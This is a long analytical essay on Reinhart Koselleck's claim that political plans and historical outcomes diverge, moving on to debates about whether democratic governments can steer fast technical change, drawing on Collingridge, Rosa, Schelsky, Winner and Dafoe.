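Koselleck argues that Roosevelt was right, but in the opposite sense to the one he intended. Governments stopped beginning wars only in that they no longer declared them. Instead there were interventions, punitive actions and, above all, civil wars, supposedly fought to avoid a nuclear war and with no foreseeable end. Koselleck also wrote in 1977 that no peace treaty had ended the Second World War. (This was true of Germany, but Japan had signed a treaty with most of its former enemies in 1951.) He wonders whether Roosevelt mentioned doubt because he sensed that things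 turn out differently from how people plan them. He thinks it equally possible that Roosevelt simply projected his hopes into the future, which helped to prevent their fulfilment, and he remarks that peace takes at least two parties.

The irony depends partly on a play on words, because Roosevelt wanted states to stop attacking one another, while Koselleck checks whether they still declare war. Roosevelt also had no time to carry out his plan, and his successors and Stalin had plans of their own. The case shows that a statesman's hope was not fulfilled, which is a weaker finding than that a plan diverged from its execution.

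### The British Empire and responsibility

Koselleck closes by returning to Eustace, the clergyman who was certain in 1813 that Britain's power would pass, as it had by 1977. Koselleck describes this as a long process that the victory over Germany in 1945 only accelerated, and he asks who would dare to attribute it to the deeds of individuals. Many generations had contributed to the rise of the empire by what they did or suffered. Then technical and economic conditions changed until nobody could steer the fates of continents from a small island. The British had taken a leading part in this change through their politics, science and technology. Koselleck gives no details, but the Indian railways are an obvious example. The British built them largely to move goods and troops, and Indian nationalists later travelled on them to organise a movement across the subcontinent.

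In Koselleck's view, the British therefore did not "make" the end of their empire, but it did not come upon them from outside either. He writes that it *happened*, contrary to all intentions and deeds, though certainly not without them. He concludes more generally that history always contains more or less than the given conditions do, and that people are behind this "more or less", whether they like it or not.

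For this reason Koselleck does not want to abandon the phrase "making history" altogether. He holds people responsible for any history in which they take part, even when the consequences are not their fault, and he expects them to answer for the mismatch between their intentions and the results. His example is Ireland, where British governments in the 1970s faced a conflict left over from an earlier expansion. They had become responsible for a situation that they would not have created at that time even if they had been able to. They could not end it by an act of will, because nobody can simply undo the effects of economic exploitation, political slavery and religious oppression.

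Koselleck separates responsibility from guilt, which largely answers the objection that it is unfair to hold people responsible for results that, on his own thesis, they cannot control. A British minister in 1977 was not to blame for the settlement of Protestants in Ulster in the seventeenth century, but he held an office that could act on its consequences. Koselleck does not explain what answering for the gap between plans and outcomes requires in practice. At the least, his view rules out two excuses. A politician cannot claim, as Weishaupt did, that he is only carrying out what history will do anyway. He also cannot plead that he meant well and that the result surprised him, because if outcomes always differ from plans, he should have expected this and kept some means of correcting his own.

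### How much the cases prove

Engels promised that results would increasingly match intentions, whereas Koselleck attacks the idea of a perfect match. Suppose a government's plans miss their targets by 40 per cent in one decade, 20 in the next, then 10, and so on, halving each time. The miss never reaches zero, so Koselleck is right that plans and results always diverge, but Engels is also right that they are converging. To contradict Engels, Koselleck would have to show that the gap cannot shrink very far.

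Koselleck's examples suggest two reasons why outcomes might not match plans. First, other people have plans too, as he says of Hitler's opponents and of Roosevelt's peace. Second, the given conditions change so slowly that no one can rearrange them within a political career. Koselleck does not discuss Engels's answer to the first reason, which is that the end of classes would reduce the conflict between people's plans.

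Bayertz and Hoesch (2019), in *Die Gestaltbarkeit der Geschichte* (The Shapeability of History), also complain that writers on the subject too often take makeability in the most demanding sense, as something that a history either has or lacks. The philosopher Karl Popper, for instance, associated grand designs for society with totalitarianism and recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which governments make small changes and learn from them. Bayertz and Hoesch object that a policy of small steps is itself a programme for shaping society. If writers recognise only complete planning and surrender to fate, they overlook everything in between, where nearly all actual politics takes place.

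The choice of cases is a further problem. Koselleck deliberately selected four men who seemed to count against his argument, which gives them more weight than four taken at random, but four cases cannot establish "always". The selection also favors his argument because each man wanted to change the order of a nation or of the world, where there are many opponents and the consequences continue for generations. A narrower undertaking might give a different result. In 1966 the member states of the World Health Organization decided to eradicate smallpox within ten years, and the campaign began in January 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The campaign missed its deadline by about ten months but otherwise did what its planners had intended.

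Smallpox eradication did have effects that nobody planned, as a defender of Koselleck could point out. Countries stopped vaccinating, which left younger people without the protection the vaccine also gave against mpox, a related virus. American and Soviet laboratories kept samples, and governments later worried that someone would use smallpox as a weapon. But if such effects are enough to confirm Koselleck's thesis, then every human action confirms it and no possible event could count against it. The thesis then can't help a government judge which of its plans will work.

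Koselleck's thesis would be testable if it were more specific. It could mean that large political projects usually miss the aims their leaders cared about most, and that this continues even as people learn more. To check this, one could collect goals that governments wrote down in advance with a target date, and count how many they reached by period and field. A rising share of successes would count against Koselleck. Even his own examples don't all support this version of the thesis. Hitler's case clearly does, Bismarck's does only if one looks decades ahead to the fall of his empire, and Roosevelt's United Nations has had a mixed record.

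Koselleck's two claims are also in tension. He infers from all previous history that plans will always miss, but he also says that the future is open, so it may be unlike the past. Engels relied on this possibility when he wrote that people had made history unconsciously "up to now". Koselleck could escape the difficulty by insisting that the gap between plans and outcomes is a permanent feature of how people act in time, which past cases illustrate but need not prove. Jan Andres Hartmann seems to read him this way in ZfL's *Geschichte im Widerstreit*, a 2026 collection of essays about Koselleck. The title of Hartmann's chapter calls Koselleck an "ontologist of unavailability", someone who thinks history is by nature beyond human control. On this reading, counterexamples cannot refute the thesis, but the four witnesses give it little support.

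### Breaking a toy and building a table

Part of the dispute comes from the verb "make". Kurt Bayertz, a German philosopher, distinguishes its meanings in his introduction to the volume he edited with Hoesch. A child who drops a toy makes it broken, in the sense of causing the damage. The father who repairs it also causes something, but he has to want the result, know what the toy looked like when it worked, and have the right tools and spare parts. Bayertz calls this more demanding kind of making "shaping" and models it on a carpenter building a table.

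Bayertz thinks people obviously make history in the sense of causing it. Historical events do not occur without human action, and anyone who sees God, fate or a world spirit behind them has a great deal to prove. Such an explanation would also relieve people of responsibility, which Bayertz finds intolerable in the case of the Holocaust. Shaping history is much rarer. Napoleon wanted to become consul and then emperor, and to conquer Egypt and later Russia. He certainly made history in doing so, but whether he meant to shape history itself is a separate question. Bayertz concludes that shaping history, unlike making it, requires wanting to do so.

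The distinction between causing and shaping events makes Koselleck's claims seem much less paradoxical. When he says that Hitler made history, but differently from the way he thought, he means that Hitler caused enormous events and failed to shape them. When he says that the British did not make the end of their empire, he means that they helped to cause it but did not shape it. If responsibility goes with causing, the distinction also explains how people can be responsible for results they never chose. Only Ireland does not quite fit, because the ministers of 1977 had not caused the original situation and were responsible as the successors of people who had.

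Bayertz contrasts shaping history with a carpenter's work to show why it is so difficult. Making a table takes a few square metres and a few days, so the carpenter can keep most disturbances out of the workshop, short of an earthquake. Politics can't be shielded in this way, and something unforeseen can interfere at each step towards a political goal. The carpenter also works alone, while history results from the combined actions of many people, much as Engels describes in his letter to Bloch. Sometimes they all do the same thing and defeat their own purposes, as when every fishing crew tries to increase its catch until the fish are gone. In other cases they work directly against each other, like a conqueror and the country he invades, and the outcome is uncertain.

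These reasons explain Koselleck's gap between plans and outcomes, which the four witnesses only illustrate. They also imply that the gap will be smaller for a government that controls most of what affects its goal and faces few opponents, since its situation is closer to the carpenter's. The smallpox campaign had much in common with that situation, because a virus cannot plan how to defeat a vaccination campaign.

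Bayertz also asks who is supposed to make history. An agent must be able to form intentions and carry them out. Individuals can do this, and so can sufficiently unified groups, but humanity as a whole cannot, at least for the foreseeable future. So if "man makes history" refers to mankind acting together, as it does in Engels's leap, no agent yet exists that could do it. This is a better objection to Engels than Koselleck's, because it also applies to partial control.

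### Rohbeck's objection

The philosopher Johannes Rohbeck (2019), in *Koselleck und die Geschichtsphilosophie des 18. Jahrhunderts*, accuses Koselleck of radicalising contingency, the fact that events could have gone otherwise, until it becomes absolute. He finds Koselleck's essay ambiguous because it first warns against rejecting makeability wholesale, then ends with given conditions that people cannot change. Rohbeck takes that ending to be the real thesis, which he calls the unavailability of history.

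Rohbeck also doubts that anyone ever held the view Koselleck argues against. Enlightenment thinkers believed that human beings, and no longer God, direct their history, but not that people could fully carry out their intentions. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote that people who pursue immediate advantages "arrive at ends which even their imagination could not anticipate". Marx said much the same, and Koselleck agrees with him. Rohbeck therefore finds it hard to understand why Koselleck felt he had to distance himself from the classical philosophy of history.

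Ferguson is strong evidence for this. Koselleck concedes that his thesis is older than the eighteenth century, so it cannot refute a whole period whose leading authors accepted it. His criticism does apply to Weishaupt. Rohbeck is less convincing when he says that Koselleck contradicts himself by accusing the philosophers of history of both treating history as an independent power and believing that people can plan it. Koselleck is reporting a contradiction in Weishaupt, who believed both and claimed to be speeding up a process that would reach its goal without him.

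Rohbeck's main concern is practical, because the world faces urgent problems that require political intervention. He thinks contingency can support action as well as discourage it. If history is open, it offers possibilities that people have a political and moral duty to use. In a Spanish version of the paper, *Koselleck and the philosophy of history in the 18th century* (2020), he describes these possibilities more modestly, as limited horizons for action in a history that nothing determines in advance. According to Bayertz and Hoesch, he fears that people will use unavailability as an excuse to stop working for long-term goals. He would keep makeability as a regulative idea, a principle that guides conduct even though nobody has shown it to be true.

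This resembles Kant's argument that moral effort presupposes a belief in its success. One objection is that an assumption may encourage people and still be false. Hitler also drew energy from the belief that he could make history. People can also have good reasons to act without that belief. Andreas Urs Sommer, another contributor to the volume edited by Bayertz and Hoesch, discusses the eighteenth-century philosopher Johann Nicolas Tetens. Tetens argued that working to improve mankind makes sense even if nothing guarantees success, because the effort at least helps to prevent things from getting worse.

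The historian Jörn Rüsen sides with Koselleck, in an essay that Bayertz and Hoesch set against Rohbeck's. Rüsen argues that history has the structure of a story, whereas shaping it would require it to be calculable, as nature is when it follows laws. He points out that the politics inspired by Marx and Engels promised a realm of freedom but produced a totalitarian state. He concedes, however, that because things always turn out differently from what people expect, people can reinterpret their past and use it to design their future, which he calls "secondary shapeability". His main argument seems to ask too much of his opponents, since a finance minister can raise the tax on cigarettes with only a rough idea of how smokers will respond, without knowing any law of history.

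Koselleck and Rohbeck may differ less than either suggests. In the English translation of his final sentence, Koselleck writes that the given conditions change so slowly that they "escape disposition, or makeability". In the German that Rohbeck quotes, they escape *direct* disposition, but Rohbeck attaches no importance to the word. If only direct disposition is ruled out, people may still influence these conditions indirectly, through many intermediate steps over a long time. Bayertz says the same of all attempts to shape history, and also of carpentry, since a carpenter can't make a table without first sawing the boards.

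### What can be forecast

Koselleck could answer many of these objections from his work on forecasting. In 1965 he published a study of Lorenz von Stein, a German scholar of state and society. In 1852 Stein had examined whether Prussia had the historical, economic and social conditions for a constitutional order of the western European kind, and concluded that it did not. He did not predict what kind of reform would come, or when. Koselleck called this a rational prognosis of conditions, which gives the range of what is possible and what is likely without predicting particular events.

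Hoffmann and Franzel, who translated a later volume of Koselleck's essays, show how he developed the idea into a general theory. One of his last essays opens with a joke by the Viennese playwright Johann Nestroy, who said that love stories always revolve around the same thing, but start and end so differently that watching them never gets boring. Koselleck thought this was true of history as a whole. Events surprise the people who live through them, yet they take place within structures that repeat themselves. Some of these structures are natural or biological, some are institutions such as work and law, and others are linguistic. A court follows the same procedure in every trial, for instance, but nobody knows beforehand which trial will bring down a minister. Koselleck held that people have to know what repeats itself to recognise what is new.

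Langewiesche (2021) asks in the subtitle of *Historische Anthropologie und Sprache bei Reinhart Koselleck* whether this kind of forecasting brings back the old maxim that history is the teacher of life. It does so only to a limited extent. Readers who followed the maxim looked to similar past cases to learn what to do. A forecast of conditions helps them see which undertakings have no basis and which might succeed, but they still have to decide what to do. Koselleck's Bismarck acted as if he had such a forecast when he waited for conditions to become favorable and then moved quickly.

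The distinction between conditions and events makes the divergence thesis more useful. It implies that people will forecast slowly changing conditions better than single events, and that plans that depend on a particular event will fail more often than those that depend only on conditions. Both predictions can be tested. The distinction also allows plans and outcomes to diverge to different degrees, and it gives Rohbeck the room for action he wants, although Koselleck limits that room more narrowly.

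The drawback is vagueness. Eustace was right that Britain would lose its power, and he sensibly declined to say who would profit, but he gave no date. An undated forecast that an empire will fall is very unlikely to be proved wrong. A government deciding this year whether to build a naval base needs to know whether the fall will come in ten years or in a hundred and fifty. Stein's forecast was more useful because he named the specific conditions that Prussia lacked, so readers could watch whether they were developing.

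Forecasts of this kind also depend on conditions changing more slowly than the events that take place under them. Koselleck ends his essay by saying that they do, but the example he gives just before this casts doubt on it. Technical and economic conditions had changed so much within a few generations that Britain could no longer rule its empire, and someone who extrapolated from the conditions of 1850 would have been badly wrong about 1950. Where inventions keep changing the conditions, a forecaster can rely less on repetition. Koselleck had already considered in other work how technical change affects political freedom.

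## Why technical change may outrun political planning

Koselleck never set out a theory of technology. Consolati (2023) notes in *Technology, Accelerated History, and the Plurality of Historical Times* that the lexicon of political concepts Koselleck edited has no entry for the word. But Koselleck kept returning to the subject from the 1950s onwards, and Consolati brings his scattered remarks together. In them, Koselleck goes beyond the thesis that plans and outcomes diverge in every age. He adds that in a society that technology keeps changing, governments need plans more than before, but the plans tend to come too late.

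In a 1973 essay on the structure of historical time, Koselleck suggested that technical conditions could delay political planning, paradoxical as that might seem. For most of the past, the pace of politics depended on nature. Armies had to wait for dry roads, and treasuries for the harvest. By the time Koselleck wrote, the share of people in industrial countries who worked on the land had fallen from about 90 per cent to 10, and even they depended less on natural conditions. Technology had also shortened the time that decisions and actions took in war and politics. Yet Koselleck thought that statesmen's freedom of action "seems to shrink the more it becomes dependent upon technical factors".

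He gave no example, but electricity provides one. An energy minister can reach every power station in the country within minutes, but replacing them with another kind would take sites, grid connections, trained engineers and perhaps fifteen years. Hospitals and trams need power in the meantime, so she has to keep the old system running while she builds the new one. A king whose subjects burned wood could not send orders as quickly, but he had no grid to maintain.

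In a later essay, Koselleck argued that people could solve the environmental crisis, if at all, only through more research and technical progress. But nobody can foresee what someone will invent, or when, where and how quickly. Karl Popper had argued that predicting future knowledge is logically impossible. A government that relies on inventions to meet an environmental target therefore cannot schedule when they will arrive.

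Put together, these remarks amount to an argument with three premises:

- Technical change accelerates, so the conditions that a plan assumes last for a shorter time than they used to.
- Nobody can foresee which inventions will come, or when.
- Politics comes to depend on technical systems that it cannot quickly replace.

If technical change is fast, inventions are unpredictable, and a government depends on technical systems, then it has to plan, but its plans will lag behind events. A government that could foresee inventions could prepare for them however fast they came, and one that did not depend on technical systems could let them change without doing anything.

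Acceleration matters because it makes experience a weaker guide to the future. In the peasant world of two hundred years ago, parents handed down the skills their children would need, and new tools spread so slowly that people could adopt them without discarding what they knew. Railways and telegraphs then made acceleration noticeable in daily life. Until then, Christians had known it only as the belief that God would shorten time before the end of the world. Consolati concludes that technology both sustains and undermines the belief that people can make history.

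### How Prussia lost hold of its industry

Koselleck's fullest example is Prussia, which he examined in a 1967 book on the decades before the revolution of 1848. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, its officials began to reform the state from above. They hoped that reforms would make a revolution unnecessary, and they wanted industry to grow. According to Consolati, a central part of their plans was to advance technology and support its "autonomous" development. Cameralism, an older school of administration, had regarded technology as a means for the government to control production.

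The plan's success produced people who did not fit into it. Industry drew in free workers who belonged to none of the legal estates into which Prussian society was divided. It also enriched manufacturers with little education, whom neither the estates nor the officials trusted with public office. The state trained technical experts, but more and more of its civil servants left for private firms. Koselleck wrote that the state still supplied the expertise "but no longer had it at its own disposal". The railways then required investment on a scale that the administration could not plan. Meanwhile, the conflict over the condition of the workers grew into a conflict over the constitution.

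Borrowing for railways raised the constitutional question directly. In 1820 the king had promised not to take on new state debt without the consent of a national assembly of the estates, and for twenty-seven years the crown avoided calling one. In 1847 Frederick William IV needed a loan for a line from Berlin to Königsberg, so he summoned a United Diet. He would not agree to regular meetings, and its members refused the loan. The revolution broke out the following year.

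According to Hoffmann and Franzel, Koselleck saw a clash in Prussia between law, administration and society, which changed at different speeds. Law is slow by nature, because it depends on repetition. A judge has to treat the next case like the last one, even if society has changed since the legislator wrote the rule, and the rule can then cause injustice.

The Prussian case supports the premise about dependence best. The government wanted railways, could not build them alone, and had to turn to people it had kept out of power. It gives much less support to the idea that governments fail because inventions are unforeseeable. Trains had run between Liverpool and Manchester since 1830, and Prussian officials could go and look at them. Koselleck himself described how technical developments spread from England to other countries, which then had to catch up, and a country that follows another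 can see much of what is coming.

The government also caused some of the delay itself. Its officials had chosen to let industry develop on its own, and the crown had put off an assembly for a generation. Prussia's loss of control over the railways was long but not permanent. A law of 1838 reserved the state's right to buy each line after thirty years, and from 1879, roughly forty years late, Bismarck's government bought up most of the private companies.

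### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology policy, reached a similar conclusion in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) without any theory of history. He argued that to prevent harm from a technology, people have to know about the harm and be able to change the technology. His dilemma is that these two conditions are rarely met at the same time. In a technology's early stages, people could control it but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Once they do know, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

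In 1900, for example, a town council could have kept cars out of the centre with a single by-law, but no councillor could have listed their effects on the town. Ball's *Predicting the traffic jam not the automobile* mentions one, the retail parks on the edges of towns. By 1970 everyone could see the effects, but shops, jobs and houses had moved to places that people could reach only by car, and a council that banned cars would have cut residents off from their work.

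Collingridge's argument does not depend on acceleration. If cars had spread at half the speed, the council would still have learned about the retail parks only after they were built. The argument also differs from Koselleck's point that nobody knows what people will invent, because Collingridge's problem arises after the invention, when people have the machine but cannot tell what it will do to society.

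Late control is costly partly because other things have adapted to the technology, a process Collingridge called entrenchment. It also meets resistance. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes constituencies that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. The town council of 1970 faces motorists who vote and retailers who employ people. The second half of the dilemma is therefore as much about power as about time, and a council with a large enough majority might still act.

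Entrenchment can also follow from planning itself. In what Collingridge called the hedging circle, energy planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they err towards high forecasts of demand and build enough power stations to meet them. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply by using more electricity. Demand then rises roughly as forecast, and the planners conclude that they were right to build. Like the soothsayer in Kant's essay, they bring about the events they predict, but they make their predictions honestly.

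Collingridge thought governments could ease the dilemma by keeping several options open, preferring technologies with low fixed costs, and avoiding decisions that they cannot take in small steps. Suppose a region expects to need 1,000 megawatts more in ten years. It can build one large station that takes ten years, or twenty stations of 50 megawatts, two each year. If demand stops growing after four years, the large station has used perhaps 40 per cent of its budget and produces nothing. The small ones already supply 400 megawatts, and the region can stop ordering more. However, each megawatt from a small station may cost more.

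Collingridge's advice amounts to steering technology in small steps instead of planning it, but it has limits. Some projects can't be done in small steps, since a half-built railway tunnel is useless. Genus and Stirling also criticise him for not saying who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over the firms and ministries that promote it. For example, a region can order small power stations only if the companies that build large ones don't decide its energy policy.

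### Deliberation at its own speed

A third version of the argument starts from democracy. In *Resonant Sovereignty*, the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues that a political community is sovereign only as long as it can keep its decisions in step with society, markets and technology, either by setting their pace or by following it. He thinks modern societies are losing this ability because they have to grow, speed up and innovate just to keep their institutions as they are. A firm that does not speed up loses business to a competitor that does. In an interview (Torres and Rosa, 2021), he calls acceleration a structural requirement of modern capitalist societies, which continues even though many people dream of a slower life.

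Democratic decisions have no comparable way of speeding up. Development and Cooperation's *Time constraints make democracy look dysfunctional*, which draws on Rosa, lists the steps: someone must analyse the new phenomenon, others must design measures, and politicians must choose among them and then persuade voters. A faster computer helps with the analysis but does little for a trade union and an employers' federation that need six months to find out what they can both accept. As technology speeds up, politicians also have less time for each question. Rosa uses the term desynchronisation for politics falling out of step with the rest of society.

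The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules meant to govern it. In *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*, a research proposal on how democracies solve problems, Van Kersbergen observes that governments regularly propose rules that are outdated as soon as they take effect.

The size of the gap depends on how long legislation takes and how quickly the technology changes. Suppose a parliament needs four years from noticing a problem to bringing a law into force. If a new generation of the technology appears every eight years, the law can take effect while the generation it describes is still in use. If one appears every year, the law arrives four generations late. This can happen even when the technology changes at a steady rate, as long as it changes faster than parliament legislates. If the technology accelerates and parliament does not, the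 gap grows. The gap also depends on what the law says. A law that forbids one named chemical becomes outdated when manufacturers switch to another, but a limit on how poisonous a product may be still applies.

Van Kersbergen thinks this forces democracies either to bypass their own procedures to act in time or to follow them and solve problems badly. He expects either choice to increase citizens' disappointment with democracy.

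Rosa responds by redefining sovereignty. His "soft sovereignty" rests on responsiveness instead of control. A community maintains living relationships, which he calls "axes of resonance", with its citizens, its natural surroundings, its history and other political communities. This may describe a better kind of politics, but it does not show how a parliament could regulate a product that will be obsolete in a year. It also gives up the ambition to control change, which a government needs if the change is dangerous.

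### Is everything getting faster?

Koselleck's evidence for acceleration consists largely of what people said about their own times. In 1884 the philosopher Ludwig Büchner wrote that a century now brought nearly as much progress as a thousand years had in earlier periods. In 1851 the French poet and politician Lamartine counted eight systems of rule and ten governments since his birth in 1790. But Lamartine was describing politics, and his count suggests that politics can change very fast without machines driving the change. Büchner's remark could also have been made in almost any decade since, so it may reflect how change feels more than how fast it happens.

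Vostal (2021), in *Social Acceleration*, accepts that modern societies have sped up but finds many claims about this inflated. He cites diaries in which people in the United States and Western Europe recorded how they spent each day. Over about fifty years, these showed little change in total paid and unpaid work, and if anything a decrease. Some people may say they are busy because it sounds important. Vostal adds that a young single mother feels time pressure differently from other people, and that some people enjoy a fast life.

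These findings weaken the claim that a whole society is speeding up helplessly, but they do much less to weaken the argument about planning, because a person can work the same hours as her grandmother while the machines around her change every year. Rosa, in *What is Social Acceleration*, separates deliberate technical acceleration from faster turnover in jobs, partners and party loyalties, and the argument about planning depends only on the technical kind. The evidence for technical acceleration is better, at least for how quickly new products spread. Van Kersbergen reports that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, had 100 million users within two months. He considers Rosa's theory the strongest available, though too imprecise about the causes and consequences of acceleration.

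Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, disputes the inference that governments lose control of processes because they are fast. Governments can regulate some fast processes, such as investment decisions by firms on their own territory. They also struggle with slow ones, such as global warming and the ageing of Western populations, which has been visible for decades. Saward concludes that there is no general relation between how fast something moves and how well a state can steer it. This is a strong objection to Rosa, but Collingridge could accept it, since his dilemma concerns the order in which people gain knowledge and lose control. Climate change fits his account, because the world had built its economy around coal and oil before most governments took the warming seriously.

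### Faster politics and slower machines

Political decisions can also be much faster than usual. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. The House of Commons passed it through all its stages in one day. Van Kersbergen grants that democracies adapt well to emergencies, but notes that they often do this by suspending their normal procedures. Members of Parliament who have one day for a long bill cannot examine it closely or hear from many of the people it affects.

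In ordinary times the time savings are smaller. Suppose a law takes four years, with one year for officials to analyze and draft it and three for parties and interest groups to negotiate. If new tools cut the officials' work in half, the law takes three and a half years. To save more time, the government has to shorten the negotiation, which Rosa thinks democracy cannot do without. It can avoid some negotiation by letting an agency update technical details under a law parliament has already passed. Parties and interest groups then negotiate the aims once, and the agency can adjust the numbers every year.

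Saward argues that politicians can change how urgent a matter seems. A mayor may announce that she is acting immediately while she consults widely behind the scenes, or she may calm the public with a show of patience while she prepares a quick decision. This can protect a careful decision from demands for immediate action, though it does not make a law pass any sooner.

Governments can also delay a technology until it has been tested. Since 1962 American law has required manufacturers to show that a new drug is effective, as well as safe, before they sell it. Regulators can therefore assess a drug before millions of people take it, but patients who might have benefited have to wait. Rosa would add that whoever slows down loses out to competitors, which is a serious problem for a country whose rivals don't impose the same delay. The problem is manageable for medicines because foreign companies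 have to pass the same test to sell to Americans.

### Effects that people saw coming

Koselleck's own material shows that people sometimes foresee the effects of a technology early. He reports that opponents of the railway recognised and feared that it would make society more democratic. They could not have predicted the timetable of 1900, but they understood that carrying all classes at the same speed would weaken a social order built on rank. Collingridge likewise thought that people could avoid large mistakes without knowing the details of a new technology, by learning from similar decisions. In case studies that included high-rise housing, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, he found the same warning signs, such as long construction times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. A minister can check a proposal for these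 signs before construction begins.

When a government fails to act on a harm that someone foresaw, the cause may be its demand for evidence rather than the law lagging behind technology. Andrews notes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that public policy often requires evidence of harm before legislators or administrators will act. That requirement is a choice about who bears the risk while the evidence is missing, and it guarantees that the rules will come after the harm, however slowly the technology develops.

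Leaded petrol shows how this works. American companies began selling it in 1923, when a ban would have cost little. In 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference on its dangers, where the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A committee of experts found insufficient grounds for a ban and recommended further research. Sales resumed in 1926. Much of that research came from Robert Kehoe, medical adviser to the company that sold the lead additive. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge used Kehoe as his example of how a few experts can dominate a field, because Kehoe's findings in the 1930s led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. The United States did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996. The additive had hardly changed since 1923, so the speed of technical change cannot explain the delay.

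## Whether technology follows a course nobody chooses

A quicker American government could have banned leaded petrol in 1925, but the country would still have been rebuilding itself around the car, a change nobody had ever put to a vote. Several twentieth-century thinkers saw this as the deeper problem. They held that a government could react at once and know everything, and still have no say over the direction of technical change. If they are right, faster procedures and better forecasts would help a government follow technical change more closely but not direct it.

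### Heidegger's question

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger gave the magazine *Der Spiegel* an interview in September 1966, on condition that it not appear in his lifetime. The magazine printed it on 31 May 1976, five days after his death. Heidegger said that a decisive question was which political system, if any, could suit the technological age. He had no answer, but he was "not convinced that it is democracy". He expected no more from rule by technicians, because he thought a technological state would be the most submissive and blindest servant of technology's power.

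Heidegger's reason lies in what he meant by technology. In a 1954 essay he described it as a way of seeing in which everything appears as stock, ready for people to order and use. He called this *Gestell*, which translators usually render as "enframing". One example was a power station on the Rhine, which turns the river into a supplier of water pressure. When officials notice damage to such a river, they measure its flow, set targets and manage it more carefully, so they still treat it as stock. On this view, every attempt to master technology spreads the same outlook further. Heidegger told his interviewers that people could not master technology by themselves, and that "only a god can still save us".

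Heidegger's argument is about an attitude, and nearly all government decisions about technology fall outside it. In 1978 Austrian voters narrowly refused to let a finished nuclear power station start up, and a coal-fired one later went into service nearby. Heidegger could have said that both plants involve treating nature as stock. But the voters had chosen which risks to live with, and his argument gives no reason to think an autocrat would have chosen better.

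Heidegger's dislike of democracy also had little to do with technology. He joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and led Freiburg University under the new regime for a year. According to The New York Review of Books, he despised the party system of the Weimar Republic, liked to quote Homer's line that the rule of the many is not good, and complained to a friend in 1974 that Europe was "being ruined from below with 'democracy'". In the *Spiegel* interview he still credited National Socialism with moving towards an adequate relationship to technology, and faulted its leaders for thinking too narrowly. His question is worth asking, but he gave no evidence for his view, because he never compared how democracies and dictatorships had dealt with particular technologies.

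### Schelsky's technical state

West German sociologists gave the term "technical state" a more exact meaning. Haferkamp (1987), in *Technischer Staat und neue soziale Kontrolle*, traces it to a 1961 text by Helmut Schelsky and asks in his subtitle whether the idea is only a myth of sociology.

In Schelsky's account, the state gradually loses its room for political choice as it takes over tasks too large for anyone else, such as electricity networks and armaments, and needs specialists to run them. The more the specialists know, the fewer options they can defend, until in the limiting case one solution is best and the politician can only approve it. In the passage that Greven (1987) quotes, Schelsky concludes that the old power of persons over persons disappears. *Sachgesetzlichkeiten*, constraints that lie in the subject matter itself, replace political norms and laws, and nobody can enact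 them by a political decision. Democracy then loses its "classical substance", because citizens cannot usefully vote on what is technically correct.

Technical requirements do settle some public decisions. The operators of an electricity grid must match supply to demand from second to second, and a parliament that voted otherwise would cause a blackout. But technical knowledge settles a question only after someone has chosen the aim. Suppose two routes for a bypass would save drivers the same time. One costs 40 million euros and passes 200 houses, while the other costs 60 million and passes 20. Engineers can establish these figures, but the better route depends on what quiet is worth. The more expensive route spares 180 houses for an extra 20 million euros, or about 111,000 each, so a council should choose it only if it values quiet at more than that per house.

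Greven objects that political and social conditions first produced the seemingly technical threat. According to Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik (2011), the earlier sociologist Max Weber had thought a purely technical state impossible. The same article places Schelsky's theory in the 1950s and 1960s, when people in all political camps believed that industrial societies could be planned. Schelsky shared the confidence in experts and drew from it the unwelcome conclusion that if experts can work out the one correct plan, nobody has anything left to choose, and the belief that people can make history is self-defeating.

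### Winner's reverse adaptation

The American political theorist Langdon Winner did not think that technologies converge on a best solution. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977) he asked why people so often feel that technology is out of control, and he looked for the cause in large technical organisations. Dotson (2015) credits him with the first analysis of what technological determinism implies for politics.

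Winner calls his central mechanism reverse adaptation. People adapt their ends to the means they already have, though they usually think they choose the end first. A large technical system needs steady demand, supplies and legal permission to run at all, and its managers use their money and connections to secure these by influencing the market, the regulators and what the public thinks it needs. When they have finished the original task, they look for another that fits the equipment. NASA is a plausible example. By the time of the Moon landings it had launch sites, contractors and a large staff of engineers. Its leaders wanted a programme that would keep these sites and people at work, and they got the space shuttle.

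Collingridge describes a similar process, entrenchment, but Winner adds that people's purposes also change, so they may no longer notice that they have given anything up. Nobody needs to intend the overall result, because each organisation looks after its own system and the effects combine.

The title of Winner's book, *Autonomous Technology*, overstates the effect of this mechanism. People do the lobbying, advertising and defending of budgets, and laws can restrict all three. On Winner's account, the public does not choose the course of technology, but some people choose large parts of it. He did not think the public was helpless, and he proposed that people take some systems apart as an experiment, to learn what they had come to depend on and whether they wanted it back.

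### Dafoe's mechanism

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, gave the idea its most testable form in a 2015 paper, *On Technological Determinism*. He observes that scholars mostly use the term to dismiss claims they reject. He uses it for views that put more weight than others on the two claims MacKenzie separated, that technology develops by itself and that it shapes society. Determinism is then a matter of degree, and a writer may strongly support one claim but not the other, as Marx does in MacKenzie's reading.

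Dafoe also examines the word "technology", because the strength of a claim about technology's effects depends on what the word covers. If it covers only devices, the claim that guns transform a state is bold, since guns do nothing by themselves. If it also covers the drill, factories and tax offices that a modern army needs, the claim is much safer but less interesting, because it counts a large part of society as part of the cause.

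Dafoe argues that determinists and their opponents can both be right because they work on different scales. Constructivists, who hold that social groups shape technologies, usually examine a short period closely. In the 1880s, for instance, athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and dangerous, while other riders wanted something lower, and the design that won depended on who was buying. Someone studying three centuries of transport will hardly notice that contest, but will see cheap personal vehicles spreading wherever industry went.

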